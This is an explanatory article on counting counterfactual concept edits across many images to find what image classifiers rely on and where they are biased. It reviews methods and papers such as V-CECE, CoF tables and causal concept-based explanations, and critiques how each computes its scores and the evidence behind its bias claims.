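# Counting counterfactual edits across many images to find what a classifier relies on and where it is biased

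## What a counterfactual edit is and why edits are counted across images

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The calculation behind a label can involve millions of numbers that are hard to interpret, so researchers often alter the picture and check whether the label changes. An alteration that changes the label is a counterfactual edit. It supports the claim that the label would have been different if the altered feature had been different. Collecting such edits over many pictures can reveal what a classifier depends on in general, sometimes including things nobody had suspected.

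*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that takes images and text and answers in text. It labelled a street photograph with a car blocking the way ahead "Stop". After an image generator removed the car and filled the gap, the label changed to "Move".

Here "Stop" is the source class, the image's current label, and "Move" is the target class, the label the researchers want the edits to produce. The car is a concept, something in an image that a person can name. Deleting it is a concept edit, and so is inserting a concept or replacing one with another. A method usually proposes several concept edits for one image, which together are the image's edit set. A label change occurs when the classifier gives the edited image a different label from the original.

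Altering a few pixels can also flip a label, as Spanos and colleagues point out, but knowing which pixels did it tells a person almost nothing about why. The edits are therefore made to things with names. The explanation also applies to a particular classifier, not to the scene. DenseNet-121, a conventional image-recognition network, still labeled the same photograph "Stop" after the car was removed. Its label changed only at the sixth edit, after some pavement and a building had also been removed.

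### Why one explanation is not enough

Removing the car explains one decision, so it is a local explanation. A global explanation summarises many decisions. *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations* (Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a doctoral student, also a musician, whose bank has refused a loan. A local explanation lists what this applicant would have to change to get the loan, while a global one describes what musicians, or doctoral students, usually have to change.

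A local explanation can mislead someone looking for bias. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) warns that it may suggest a model ignores race or gender when the model does use them across the whole population. It may also exaggerate a quirk of one image. If deleting a lamp changes a classifier's label from "bedroom" to "kitchen", the lamp might matter only because of where it stands in that room, or because the classifier was already so close to choosing "kitchen" that almost any edit would have changed the label.

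A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means, such as a copyright watermark that appears on many photographs of horses. Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because the test images often come from the same source and contain the same cue. Reading explanations one at a time could find them in principle, but rare cases are easy to miss. In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (Hinns and Martens, 2024), removing watermarks changed the label in only about 1 percent of the collection. At that rate, a person who examines 20 randomly chosen images has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no such case, and needs roughly 300 images for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one, which could still be a quirk.

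Counting edits across the whole collection groups those scattered cases under one concept, though a rare concept will still rank low unless the count is adjusted for how rarely it appears. Some evidence suggests that pooled explanations help people notice a bias, and that how they are pooled matters. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, built a decision model that required people of one race to change twice as many things about themselves to get a favourable result. They showed 21 participants either a short set of rules summarising the required changes by racial group, or an average of individual explanations. Of those who saw the rules, 90 percent detected the bias and 70 percent described it correctly. Of the ten who saw the averages, two detected it and none could describe it.

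The groups were tiny, and the two kinds of explanation came from different methods, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the summary. A follow-up with 36 more people had less one-sided results. With a small neural network, 88.9 percent of those who saw the rules detected the bias, compared with 44.4 percent of the other group. With logistic regression, a much simpler model, 88.9 percent of each group detected it, although more of those who saw the rules could describe it.

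### Why averaging heat maps fails

The most common local explanation of an image classifier is a heat map (also called a saliency or attribution map), which marks the pixels that contributed most to the label. Averaging the heat maps of many images gives a poor global explanation, because the same position can show different things in different images, such as sky in one photograph and a curtain in another. Averaging works tolerably well for tables, where a column headed "income" holds income in every row.

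Hinns and Martens use the watermark to show the problem with averaging heat maps across images. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a watermark that appears in a different corner from one photograph to the next. Each heat map correctly highlights the corner containing the watermark. The average faintly highlights all four corners, but it doesn't show that the same kind of object caused each highlight. If the watermark could appear anywhere, even the corners would no longer stand out. Averaging fails here because it combines heat maps by position, and the watermark's position is irrelevant.

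Grouping similar heat maps instead of averaging them, as a method named SpRAy does, only partly helps. When Hinns and Martens applied SpRAy to handwritten digits placed in four positions, the groups reflected position more than shape. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch, 2020) describes the same weakness in photographs of skin lesions. An unusual structure at the lower edge of a lesion and a ruler at the bottom of the picture produce similar heat maps, so the method may group them together, although only the structure is medically relevant. The paper instead groups images by heat map and picture content together. A person still has to look through each group and guess what its images have in common.

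Counting named edits avoids the problem of position, because every watermark whose removal changes a label adds one to the entry "watermark", whichever corner it was in. But a person or program must have a name for the thing in advance. Hinns and Martens note that a standard program for dividing images into named parts, trained on the 133 categories of the COCO photograph collection, cannot detect watermarks. A count that used only those categories would never list them.

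### Sensitivity, reliance and bias

A classifier is sensitive to a concept if editing the concept changes the output for some image, so one edited photograph can establish sensitivity. It relies on the concept widely if this happens across a large share of the images under study. Showing wide reliance requires counting the images whose output changes and stating which images were tested. That reliance is a bias if the concept ought to make no difference to the label. Counting can't determine this, because it requires a judgement about what the label is supposed to mean.

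Suppose that removing cars changed a classifier's output from "Stop" to "Move" in most of a large set of street scenes. The classifier would rely heavily on cars, which is reasonable because a car in the way is a good reason to stop. If removing roadside trees changed the output just as often, the classifier would be biased, because roadside trees are not a reason to stop.

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) made this distinction in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, a study of a classifier that detects smiles. They generated faces, changed one characteristic at a time, and measured the average change in the classifier's score. A large change would be expected after altering the shape of the mouth, but after adding or removing facial hair it would point to a possible bias, because a beard should be irrelevant to whether someone is smiling. The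 comparison is fair only if the edit changes nothing but the beard. Smiling was correlated with several other characteristics in their training photographs, so the researchers balanced smiling and unsmiling faces when they taught the system what each characteristic looks like. Otherwise an edit might also have added a smile.

An average score can shift without any label changing, if none of the faces was near the dividing line. It can also hide an effect, because increases on some faces can cancel decreases on others. A classifier could react strongly to beards and still average out near zero, although Denton and colleagues write that their average comes close to zero only when the classifier does not respond to the characteristic.

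The skin-lesion study gives some support to all three claims. Mikołajczyk and colleagues inserted black frames into images of lesions, and 22 percent of the frames changed the prediction from benign to malignant. This shows that the classifier is sensitive to frames, and the rate suggests that it may rely on them widely. The sensitivity is also a bias, since the frame is an artefact of the photograph and not part of the lesion. Even so, a number like this is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a finding of unfairness. Rawal and Lakkaraju recommend using their own summaries this way, and caution that such a method can hide a real bias or report one that does not exist.

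### From loan decisions to photographs

Much of the current work goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Its standard example is an applicant who earns £30,000 and does not get a loan, but would have got it with an income of £45,000. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that certain inputs had certain values, and that the model would have produced a different result if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which the paper expresses with the philosophers' phrase "closest possible world". The applicant can use the explanation to understand the decision, contest it or do something about it, without knowing how the model works. The explanation describes the model's behaviour, which need not reflect how the world works.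 One of the paper's illustrations is a person who trusts somebody more for being a Capricorn. Because the method can reveal this kind of reliance, it is also useful for finding bias.

Both the basic operation and the counting are older. A few years earlier, Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* had studied a model that flags web pages with adult content so that advertisers can avoid them. It explained each decision by a minimal set of words, meaning that removing all of them changes the class but removing only some does not. It then listed the words that occurred most often in these explanations. "Adult" and "sex" were expected. "Enter" and "age" also ranked near the top, which made sense once the researchers realised that many of the pages were entrance pages asking visitors to confirm their age. The explanations for just 100 pages used 810 different words,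 so a handful of explanations would have described the model poorly.

In 2020, Rawal and Lakkaraju extended counterfactual explanations for tabular data from individuals to groups. Their method produces two layers of rules. The outer rule picks out a group, such as foreign workers, and the inner rules give the changes that would get its members a favourable decision. They tested it on data about credit, bail and reoffending. Ley and colleagues later pointed out that comparisons between groups can mislead. If two groups are equally close to a favourable decision but the method finds a larger change than necessary for one of them, the model will appear biased against that group. Any count of edits can mislead in the same way, because unnecessary edits add as much to the total as necessary ones.

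Work on images appeared at about the same time. *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (2019) edited individual celebrity faces so that a classifier treated them as older, and the edits suggested a possible bias in the training photographs. The smile study, from the same year, averaged over many faces. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) went further towards a global explanation. It used generated faces to rank the characteristics that influenced an attractiveness classifier, and it gave the classifier an overall bias score. Pale skin was the strongest influence in favour of an "attractive" label and baldness the strongest against.

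In 2022, Filandrianos and colleagues mistakenly stated that they were, to their knowledge, "the first to explore global counterfactual explanations". Rawal and Lakkaraju had used that term for their own method two years earlier, and the work on faces had already summarised edits across many images. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that several later studies of image classifiers build on the method of Filandrianos and colleagues. Their method describes each image by a set of named concepts, finds the minimal insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one set into another, and combines these edits into a single score for each concept.

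### Did anyone show the classifier an altered image?

Filandrianos and colleagues identified edits without altering any images. They started from existing images with lists of their contents, searched for similar images that the classifier already placed in the target class, and recorded the differences between the lists. An image found this way is a retrieved counterfactual. It may also differ from the original in ways the lists don't record, such as lighting or camera angle, so a bed that appears among the differences may not have contributed to the change of label.

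Spanos and colleagues, and Hinns and Martens, altered photographs and ran the classifier again. Each altered photograph is a generated counterfactual. If the label changes, the change can be attributed to something in the alteration, though not always to the part the researchers intended. When Hinns and Martens asked a generator to replace the water with grass in one image, it also changed the faces of the people in the boat.

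A generative model can also find changes that flip the label first, with people or language models naming them afterwards. The classifier does receive altered images in this case, but each name is an interpretation that someone has to check with a further edit.

Other evidence comes from planted biases, which are shortcuts that researchers add to the training data so that they know the right answer. The question about altered images applies to these tests too. Filandrianos and colleagues recovered a planted preference for grey cubes by comparing existing images, which is evidence that such a comparison can point to the right concept even when nobody has tried the edit.

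## How the importance of a concept is computed from edits

To compare two photographs by their contents, a program needs a measure of how much their lists of concepts differ. Replacing a cat with a dog should count as a smaller change than replacing a cat with a refrigerator. Filandrianos and colleagues base this measure on a hierarchy that places each concept beneath a more general one. For photographs, they use WordNet, a database of English words that records relationships such as a dog being a kind of carnivore and a carnivore being a kind of animal.

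### What one edit costs

In such a hierarchy, cats and dogs might be mammals, ants insects, and mammals and insects animals, with a root above "animal" that covers everything. The distance between two concepts is the number of steps, up or down, on the shortest route between them. The distance from cat to dog is 2 (up to mammal, down to dog), from cat to ant is 4 (up to mammal and animal, down to insect and ant), and from cat to the root is 3 (up to mammal, animal and the root).

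Replacing one concept with another is measured by the distance between them. Deleting a concept counts as replacing it with the root, and inserting one counts as replacing the root with it. Deleting or inserting a cat therefore counts as a distance of 3, while inserting an unspecified animal counts as 1. The more specific a concept is, the larger the distance for adding or removing it.

Under these rules, a replacement never costs more than a deletion followed by an insertion, since the route through the root is always available. Replacing a cat with a dog costs 2, but deleting the cat and inserting the dog costs 6. The lowest-cost edits therefore tend to be replacements, and Filandrianos and colleagues noticed that their explanations tended to keep the number of objects in an image constant. This tendency results from the costs, so it is not evidence about the classifier. A different hierarchy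 would change the costs and sometimes the edits. Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023) extended the method in *Choose your Data Wisely* and acknowledged that path length may not be the best measure of how similar two concepts are.

Users can also set costs by hand. If the concepts include a person's age, Dervakos and colleagues suggest an infinite cost for replacing "old" with "young", because nobody can make that change. This makes sense for advising a loan applicant, but it could be a mistake when looking for bias, since edits to age may be the ones the user needs to count.

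### The cheapest way from one list to another

Turning one list of concepts into another usually takes several edits, and there are many ways to combine them. The program first drops the concepts that both lists share. It then puts the rest in two columns and matches every concept with one in the other column, choosing the pairs that give the smallest total change. This is called a bipartite matching problem. Spanos and colleagues add dummy entries to the columns, and pairing a concept with a dummy means deleting or inserting that concept. They solve the problem with the Hungarian algorithm, while the 2022 and 2023 papers use an algorithm by Richard Karp. Both algorithms find the smallest total without trying every combination, of which there are more than 3.6 million for two columns of ten concepts.

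Suppose the first image contains a cat and an insect, and the second contains only something described as an animal. The algorithm can replace the cat with the animal at a cost of 2 and delete the insect at a cost of 2, or it can delete the cat for 3 and replace the insect with the animal for 1. Both edit sets cost 4, and this is the distance between the two lists because no other set costs less (deleting both and then inserting an animal would cost 6). The algorithm returns only one of the two sets.

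A plain list of objects leaves out how they relate, so a person riding a motorcycle and a person standing beside a parked one can produce the same list. Comparing full diagrams of objects and relationships exactly is computationally hard and soon becomes impractical for a large collection. Dervakos and colleagues therefore fold each relationship into the description of an object. A cat eating a fish in water becomes three sets, "cat, eating fish", "fish, in water" and "water". The program then matches twice, first to work out how much editing it would take to turn each object in one image into each object in the other, and then to pair the objects using those amounts.

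### Which image to compare with

The matching gives a distance between any two images, but the collection may contain hundreds of images in the target class, and the two papers choose among them differently.

In 2022, Filandrianos and colleagues took every pair of images and divided the change in the classifier's output, which is the probability it assigns to each label, by the edit distance. They called the result the significance of the transformation. Its inverse, the edit distance per unit of change in output, became the length of a link between the two images. A standard shortest-path algorithm then found the shortest route from the original image to any image in the target class, which could pass through other images. In 2023, Dervakos and colleagues instead chose the image in the target class with the lowest edit distance.

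The two searches can end at different photographs. Suppose the classifier gives a bedroom a 10 percent probability of being a kitchen. One kitchen photograph is at an edit distance of 2 and has a kitchen probability of 60 percent, while another is at a distance of 3 and has a probability of 90 percent. The 2023 search picks the nearer one. If the kitchen probability stands for the whole output, the 2022 search compares 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 with 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 and picks the farther one, which has the lower ratio. The 2022 search can therefore make more edits to reach an image with a higher kitchen probability, and the extra edits go into the count.

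A detour through an intermediate image can be shorter than the direct link only if the classifier's output swings further along the way than it differs between the two ends. If the detour has two legs, each with half of the edits and half of the change in output, each leg is as long as the direct link, so the detour is twice as long. One of the 2022 examples does have a shorter detour, which goes from a "bedroom" to a "computer room" by first adding a person, and then two more people and two more laptops.

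### From edits to a score

Once every image has its edit set, the importance score is a matter of counting. Filandrianos and colleagues select a region, which is the subset of images that fit some description, and define:

importance of a concept = (number of introductions − number of removals) ÷ number of images in the region

An edit can add a concept by inserting it or by replacing something else with it, and can remove a concept by deleting it or by replacing it with something else. A positive score means that edits towards the target class add the concept more often than they remove it, and a negative score means that they remove it more often.

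The paper's worked example uses three images and a classifier that distinguishes bedrooms from veterinarians' offices. The region is "images containing an animal", with humans counted as animals, and the target class is "veterinarian's office".

| Image | Concepts | Current label | Edits towards the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, dog | veterinarian's office | none needed |
| 2 | insect | bedroom | insert human; replace insect with cat |
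| 3 | human, sofa | bedroom | replace human with cat; delete sofa |

The edits introduce a cat twice and never remove one, so "cat" scores 2/3. They remove an insect once and a sofa once, so each scores −1/3. They introduce one human and remove another, so "human" scores 0. The first image already has the target label, but it still counts among the three images in the denominator.

There is a shortcut to the same numbers. Before the edits one list in three contained a cat, and afterwards all three do, so the score is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. One list in three contained a sofa, and afterwards none does, so the score is −1/3. The shortcut always works when each list names a concept at most once, because any concept found only in the first list has to leave and any concept found only in the second has to enter, however the algorithm pairs them. The importance score is then the share of the matched target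 images that contain the concept, minus the share of the original images that contain it. (An image that already has the target label serves as its own match.)

The tie in the cat-and-insect example therefore doesn't affect the score, because both edit sets remove one cat and one insect and introduce one animal. The intermediate images of the 2022 search don't affect it either, because a concept added at one step and removed at the next makes no net contribution. The choice of the final image does affect the score, and two target images at equal distance can have quite different contents.

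It also means that the classifier influences the score only through its outputs for unaltered photographs. Suppose a classifier recognises kitchens only by their cabinets. "Refrigerator" can still get a high score if the kitchens in the collection contain refrigerators more often than the bedrooms do. The search for similar images removes some of these accidental differences, but it cannot remove a difference that nearly all the target images share.

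### Scores of zero and scores beyond one

"Human" and "dog" both score 0 in the worked example. No edit involves the dog, while one edit introduces a human and another removes one, and these cancel out. If edits across many images added people to half of them and removed people from the other half, the score would also be 0, even though every edit set involved a person. This pattern might be noise, or it might mean that people count towards the target class in one kind of scene and against it in another. Reporting introductions and removals separately would reveal the pattern, but not which explanation was right.

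The score of a general concept can also be larger than 1 or smaller than −1, because an edit to a specific concept also counts towards the concepts above it. Dervakos and colleagues describe the score of "riding a wheeled vehicle" as the sum of the scores for "riding a bicycle" and "riding a motorbike". An image that needs several edits beneath the same general concept can contribute more than one to the total.

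In the paper's test of a classifier that detects COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, the concept "symptom" scored −1.298 for edits from "negative" to "positive", and "respiratory", one level below it, scored −1.278. Among single symptoms in the published table, "runny nose" had the largest score in magnitude, at −0.22. The general concepts lead partly because they collect the counts of everything beneath them, so a ranking that mixes levels of the hierarchy favours the upper ones. By the paper's definition, the minus signs mean that the edits mostly removed symptoms, yet the text describes "symptom" as the concept inserted most often. The scores for sex in the same table follow the definition, with "female" at 0.25 and "male" at −0.254.

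### What to divide by

The papers divide their counts by different totals, so a score of 0.3 in one may not be comparable to a score of 0.3 in another. Filandrianos and colleagues divide by all the images in the region, including those that need no edit. Dervakos and colleagues divide by the number of explanations. If their method is used only on images that lack the target label, the first image of the worked example drops out, and "cat" scores 2/2 = 1 instead of 2/3. Their notation could also suggest dividing by the number of individual edits, of which the example has four, but the score of −1.298 makes that unlikely. If each edit counts once towards a concept, the total for the concept cannot exceed the number of edits, so the score would have to lie between −1 and 1.

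The formula used by Spanos and colleagues is harder to interpret. It scores an edit, such as replacing concept A with concept B, rather than a concept. The numerator is the number of insertions of B, minus deletions of A, plus replacements of A with B, minus replacements of B with A. They describe the denominator as the number of such edits in the edit set, which could mean the occurrences of that particular edit or all edits together.

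The choice of denominator matters a lot. If it were the number of times one edit occurs, a pole deleted once in the whole collection would score −1, and so would a car deleted from every image. Across eight classifiers, the most prominent concept never scored above 0.40, which fits poorly with this reading because at least one concept was probably only added or only deleted. The signs are also unclear. Spanos and colleagues apply edits in descending order of importance and say that "delete bed", for example, might rank highest, although their formula subtracts deletions. They presumably rank by size and ignore the sign.

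Hinns and Martens define a simpler quantity. They edit one named part of an image at a time and run the classifier again. The Counterfactual Frequency of a name *l*, written CoF(*l*), is the number of parts with that name, across all images, that change the label when edited. Nothing is subtracted from this count, so label changes cannot cancel each other out. Any new label counts, so there is no target class. An image with two separate trees can add two to the count for "tree". CoF is defined as a raw count, but the published tables contain percentages. Depending on the table, the denominator is all label changes found, all images, or all detected parts with that name.

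Dividing every concept's count by the same total keeps the ranking the same, but dividing each count by that concept's own total can reverse it. In the following invented example, a classifier labelled 1,000 street scenes "Stop". Researchers tried removing various things from these scenes, which changed the label 200 times in all.

| | Tree | Traffic cone |
|---|---|---|
| Images containing it | 600 | 20 |
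| Label changes after removing it | 60 | 12 |
| Share of all 1,000 images | 6% | 1.2% |
| Share of all 200 label changes | 30% | 6% |
| Share of the images containing it | 10% | 60% |

Trees rank first by either of the common totals, and traffic cones rank first by the conditional label-change rate in the last row. Both rankings are valid, since trees affect more decisions in this collection but the classifier responds far more consistently to cones. That consistency would matter if the classifier were later used near roadworks.

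The same reversal occurred in Hinns and Martens's horse and zebra photographs. Editing trees changed the label in 5.3 percent of all images, the highest rate among the seven concepts listed, and removing watermarks changed it in 1.2 percent, the lowest. When the researchers divided the number of label changes by the number of times each concept was present, watermarks rose to first place at 24.5 percent and trees fell to fifth at 16.3 percent. These figures imply that the program found watermarks in about 5 percent of the images and trees in about a third.

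A conditional rate is unreliable when a concept is rare. A concept that appears in two images and changes the label in one gets 50 percent. Hinns and Martens left out concepts found in fewer than 20 images, but even 20 images give only a rough estimate. If the label changes in 5 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent.

### What the guarantee of optimality covers

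The matching algorithms do find a minimum, and both later papers describe their edits as guaranteed in some way. The guarantee is that no set of edits with a lower total weight turns the first description into the second, given the hierarchy and its weights. A smaller change might still alter the classifier's decision.

Spanos and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that the lowest-cost set of edits may not be unique, as the cat-and-insect example shows, and that a subset of it may be enough to change the label. Their results suggest that a subset usually is enough. On photographs from Visual Genome, a large annotated collection, the method of Dervakos and colleagues listed an average of 12.15 edits to explain the decisions of ResNet18, a conventional image-recognition network. When Spanos and colleagues made edits one at a time and stopped as soon as the label changed, they needed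 about 2.5. For images that Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled "bedroom", the older method produced 121 edits with a non-zero importance score, and the newer one produced 12.

This is a large reduction, but the shorter sets are not necessarily minimal either. If removing a car would have been enough, but the program removes a tree and a pole first, all three edits end up in the set. Martens and Provost's minimal sets of words met a stricter standard, since no part of a set was enough to change the label by itself. The shorter sets also depend on the quality of the altered images, since a badly drawn patch might change the label by itself.

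Making all the edits does not guarantee that the classifier will change its label for the original photograph, although Spanos and colleagues write that "the predicted class is guaranteed to change". The classifier gave the target label to a different photograph, whose description matches the edited one, and it might not give that label to an edited version of the original. Dervakos and colleagues are more careful. In one of their examples, replacing a forest with a bedroom would turn the description of a "wild animal" image into that of a "domestic animal" image. They write that "there is no way to know" whether the classifier would change its label, because they cannot edit the pixels and run the classifier again. When Spanos and colleagues did edit the pixels, their success rate was below 100 percent for every classifier.

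This is because a list of concepts leaves out most of a photograph. Suppose two images are both described as "bed, lamp", but the classifier labels one "bedroom" and the other "hotel room". The edit distance between them is zero, so no edits are needed, and the first image keeps its label even though its description already matches that of an image in the target class. Something outside the lists caused the difference in labels, and the same can happen with any two photographs, even when their lists differ.

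*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) treats an image as the result of two inputs: *z*, the concepts people have chosen to name, and *w*, everything else. A concept edit should change *z* to *z*′ and leave *w* the same. A retrieved counterfactual has *z*′ but also a different *w*′, so if the label differs, the cause could be the concepts, the rest of the image, or the combination.

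### The probability that one change is enough

The same paper defines a quantity that a count of edits would ideally estimate. It is called the probability of sufficiency and comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. For a classifier, it answers the following question. Among images that now have the source label and lack a certain concept, how likely is it that introducing the concept would produce the target label? In symbols, with *C* for the concept:

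P(label would be the target if *C* were set to 1 | label is now the source, *C* is now 0)

The vertical bar means "given that". Setting *C* to 1 means intervening on the image, which is different from finding another image where *C* is already 1. For a removal, the 0 and the 1 swap. The condition after the bar also determines the denominator, which counts only images where the edit is possible. The 60 percent for traffic cones in the invented table is an estimate of this kind, as long as "Move" is the only other label and the edits changed only the cones.

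Bjøru and colleagues tested a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as young or old. They used a generative model to alter one characteristic of each face, then estimated the probability that the edit changed the label. Among 1,505 faces labelled young and without grey hair, adding grey hair changed the label to old with a probability of 0.318. Adding glasses did so with a probability of 0.002, and removing makeup had no measurable effect. Making the person old, including any other changes to the face that this caused, changed the label with a probability of 0.972, which indicates that the classifier responds to age.

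Grey hair was enough to change the label for 58 percent of the men, 18.1 percent of the women, and 81.4 percent of the 43 men who wore glasses. Bjøru and colleagues regard the overall figure as a reason to look for bias before anyone uses the classifier. The gap between men and women could mean that the classifier treats grey hair differently on men, or that the men's faces were already closer to the dividing line, so that any push towards "old" would have changed more of their labels.

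A classifier may still rely on a concept whose probability is near zero. If a car and a pedestrian both block a road, removing either one may leave the label at "Stop", although removing both would change it. The definition allows for changing several concepts together, but a table of single edits would miss the pair. A concept may also shift the classifier's score without changing the label. In a second test, on a classifier of attractiveness, Bjøru and colleagues compared their figures with those from TCAV, an older method. TCAV measures the share of images for which a small push towards a concept in the network's internal activations would raise the score of the target class. For arched eyebrows and women labelled unattractive, that share was 99.5 percent. Giving arched eyebrows to the young women in that group changed the label for only 3.4 percent. The researchers suggest that TCAV may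 also have picked up other features that often appear with arched eyebrows in the photographs.

Changing one concept can change others, and the probability that the label changes depends on whether the calculation includes those effects. Bjøru and colleagues built a causal model in which, for example, makeup affects how pointed a nose appears. For young women without makeup whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, adding makeup changed the label with a probability of 0.410 when its effects on other concepts were included, and 0.353 when only the makeup changed. Counting concept edits measures something closer to the lower figure, since each edit is supposed to leave everything else unchanged. The higher figure describes what would happen if a person started wearing makeup, provided the causal model is right. The researchers used a language model to help decide which concepts influence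 which, and they question some of the links, such as one from gender to smiling.

All of these figures also depend on the generator. It had only two age categories, so an edit to the hair of someone near the dividing line could also make them look slightly younger or older, and that might be what changed the label. The images with grey hair were noticeably poorer in quality than the others, probably because few people in the training photographs had it. Some of the 0.318 for grey hair may therefore be due to the poor image quality.

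## Comparing annotated photographs without altering them

The first studies to use this importance score compared unedited photographs that the classifier places in the source class with similar ones that it places in the target class. They resemble observational studies in medicine, which compare people who smoke with people who don't, without changing whether anyone smokes.

This approach needs only outputs from the classifier, so it works on systems whose owners keep the inner workings private. Its drawback, as Filandrianos and colleagues acknowledge, is that it needs annotated photographs, which few collections have. The choice of photographs also matters a great deal.

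### Bedrooms, kitchens and veterinarians' offices

For their main test in 2022, Filandrianos and colleagues examined a classifier that names the type of place in a picture. Its creators had trained it on Places, a collection of some ten million photographs. The photographs for the comparison came from COCO, whose images show everyday scenes and come with lists of objects. The researchers selected about 2,200 likely restaurants, which had to contain a dining table, a person and either pizza or a wine glass. They also selected about 2,400 likely bedrooms, which had to contain a bed and either a person, a book or a teddy bear. Another 230 or so were meant to puzzle the classifier, including ten with both a bed and a pizza. (Some images may fit more than one description.)

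A photograph in this set counted as a "kitchen" if the classifier labelled it as one. The edits from "bedroom" to "kitchen" most often removed furniture, beds and animals (especially dogs) and added home appliances (especially refrigerators). The researchers concluded that the classifier seems to treat beds as the defining feature of bedrooms and refrigerators as the defining feature of kitchens.

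That may be true, but comparing photographs of bedrooms and kitchens sorted by a person would also turn up beds and refrigerators. Filandrianos and colleagues read the removal of dogs as a sign that the bedroom photographs contained many pets, but they read the removal of beds as a fact about the classifier. Both concepts got their scores in the same way, so the count gives no reason to treat them differently.

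The edits from "bedroom" to "veterinarian's office" added animals, mostly cats and dogs, and removed furniture, electronics, televisions and, oddly, "kitchen", but not beds. The researchers traced the kitchens to photographs of studio apartments, where part of the kitchen was visible from the bed. They said the beds stayed because images of veterinarians' offices tend to include them, and counted this as an insight into what the classifier associates with those offices.

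A simpler explanation is that about half of the photographs were selected because they contained a bed, so many of the supposed veterinarians' offices were likely to have one. In the paper's example, the only edit needed was to add a cat, and the matched photograph did not show a veterinarian's office. If most of the other matches were also bedrooms with pets, the beds show only that the classifier mislabels some bedrooms.

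Such mistakes are still useful. In another example, adding a child was enough to get from "bedroom" to "playhouse", and the matched photograph was a bedroom that the classifier had mislabelled. Both photographs show bedrooms, so a real difference between bedrooms and playhouses cannot explain the different labels. The child is a plausible cause, although the two bedrooms surely differed in other ways too.

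### A computer room without computers

Edits towards the label "computer room" very often added people, but the combined result never added laptops or computers. Filandrianos and colleagues first suspected a bug, but then found that most of the photographs the classifier had labelled "computer room" contained no computers. These photographs showed people working in rooms that looked like laboratories. The researchers concluded that they had found an unknown bias, in which people mattered more than laptops.

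The inspection shows that the classifier gives this label to many pictures without a computer, but not that the people were the reason. The look of a laboratory, which a list of objects doesn't record, might have been enough by itself. The paper's abstract says the bias is in the classifier's training photographs, but the check it describes covered only the COCO images.

The selection of photographs also favoured this result. Every image had to contain a bed or a dining table, which few real computer rooms do, so the set included hardly any ordinary computer rooms. All of the likely restaurants had to contain a person, so any match from that group would too, whatever its label. The classifier may well rely on computers to label ordinary computer rooms, and this test could have missed that. Removing the people from the photographs and running the classifier again would have been more informative.

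### Repeating the test on Visual Genome

These doubts all come from confounding, which means that a difference between two groups of photographs may come from the photographs and not from the classifier. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of photographs can matter by explaining a single classifier, also trained on Places, with two annotated collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Their simplest method fits a formula that predicts the classifier's label from the objects listed for each image. It also relies entirely on unaltered photographs and their annotations, though it does not count edits.

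For "bedroom", "bed" was a leading concept with both collections. The other leading concepts were cup, tapestry, lamp and blind with ADE20k, and frame, wood, sofa and bedclothes with Pascal. For "corn field", "dog" was among the leading concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs are far more common in Pascal (12 percent) than in ADE20k (0.5 percent). The classifier was the same both times, so the differences must have come from the photographs or their annotations. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using photographs that resemble the classifier's training photographs.

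In 2023, Dervakos and colleagues reported the COCO results again and noted that a biased image collection could produce the same pattern as a biased classifier. To find out which was responsible, they repeated the test from "bedroom" to "veterinarian's office" on Visual Genome. The results were very similar, and they concluded that the biases came from the classifier.

The two collections share images, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. *Visual Genome* (2016), the paper that introduced the collection, reports that all 108,249 Visual Genome images also belong to COCO's full set of 328,000. *Exploring External Knowledge for Accurate modeling of Visual and Language Problems* (2023) reports an overlap of about 50,000 with the roughly 123,000 COCO images in a release widely used for caption research. Many of the same photographs could therefore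 have appeared in both tests.

COCO uses a fixed list of 91 object types, while crowd workers described the Visual Genome images in their own words, which produced more than 18,000 categories. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the result does not depend on COCO's list of objects or on mistakes by its annotators. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier responds to the objects themselves and not to something that occurs with them in the photographs. For example, if people tend to photograph cats in close-up, with little of the room visible, both collections would contain those close-ups, and the classifier could be responding to the close framing instead of to the cats.

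A separate collection would help, but it would still have some of the same patterns, because veterinarians' offices contain animals in any collection. A better check would use photographs in which animals were equally common in both kinds of room. Another would repeat the count with people's labels instead of the classifier's. If "cat" got the same score both times, we would learn nothing specific to the classifier from it.

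### Pedestrians and drivers

One of the 2023 tests did use labels from people, but for a different purpose. Dervakos and colleagues were testing whether their method could detect relations between objects, which a plain list of objects leaves out.

The researchers searched the web for photographs of people with bicycles and motorbikes and sorted them by hand. They put 190 in a "driver" class, for riders of either vehicle, and 69 in a "pedestrian" class, where the vehicles were parked. Visual Genome records relations inconsistently, so a relation noted in one photograph may be missing from a similar one. They therefore used a scene graph generator, a program that detects the objects in an image and the relations between them.

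The most common addition in changing "pedestrian" to "driver" was "ride wheeled vehicle", by a wide margin. Additions also included wearing a helmet, and removals included wearing a hat and having a visible seat. The rider's body usually hides the seat. Dervakos and colleagues caution that the remaining edits were rare and could well be noise.

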